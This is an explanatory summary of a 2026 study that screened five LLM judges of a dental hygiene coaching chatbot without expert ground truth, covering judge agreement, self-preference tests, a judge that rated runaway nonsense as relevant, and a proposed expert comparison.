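When human experts are scarce, researchers sometimes want to narrow down the candidate judges before asking for any ratings. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, tried this with a chatbot that coaches dental hygiene students. Three judges that can run on local hardware and two commercial ones scored responses from two small coaching models on seven qualities, such as correctness and safety.

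The screening had six stages:

1. Define what to measure.
2. Look for missing, invalid or constant scores.
3. Compare the local judges' scores with those of the commercial judges.
4. Test whether judges favour models from their own family.
5. Check whether the choice of coaching model depends on the judge.
6. Compare the judges with experts.

The researchers proposed the sixth stage but did not carry it out. In the third stage, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B agreed with the two commercial judges about as well as those judges agreed with each other on six of the seven qualities. Granite 4.2 30B reached that level of agreement on only one quality, and the researchers dropped it. They found no clear sign that any judge favoured models from its own family.

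The standard in the third stage was low because the two commercial judges' scores correlated with each other at only 0.34 on safety and 0.58 on correctness. With about 400 responses, the test could also miss sizeable differences. For relevance, Gemma's correlation was 0.16 lower than the commercial judges' correlation with each other, yet this gap was classed as no detectable difference.

Researchers can use faulty responses to reject a bad judge without asking an expert. In 35 cases, one coaching model failed to stop after its feedback and mostly added repeated, unrelated or invented text. Four judges gave these responses much lower relevance scores, but Granite gave them an average of 0.98 out of 1, almost the same as for normal responses. Researchers could also create such tests deliberately by adding nonsense to good answers.

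Screening couldn't settle a disagreement among the judges about invented claims. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the commercial judges, reported them in 39% of one coaching model's responses, while the other four judges did so in 5% to 20%. Across both coaching models, it flagged 39 responses that no other judge did. It may have flagged these wrongly, or it may have been the only judge to detect real errors. If the errors were real, choosing judges for their similarity to the others would favour those that missed them.

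Only experts could decide which explanation was right. The reference answers couldn't replace their judgment, because Claude Sonnet 5 wrote those answers and no expert had checked them. DeShong and colleagues propose that experts grade the responses without seeing the judges' scores. They would keep a judge if it agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.
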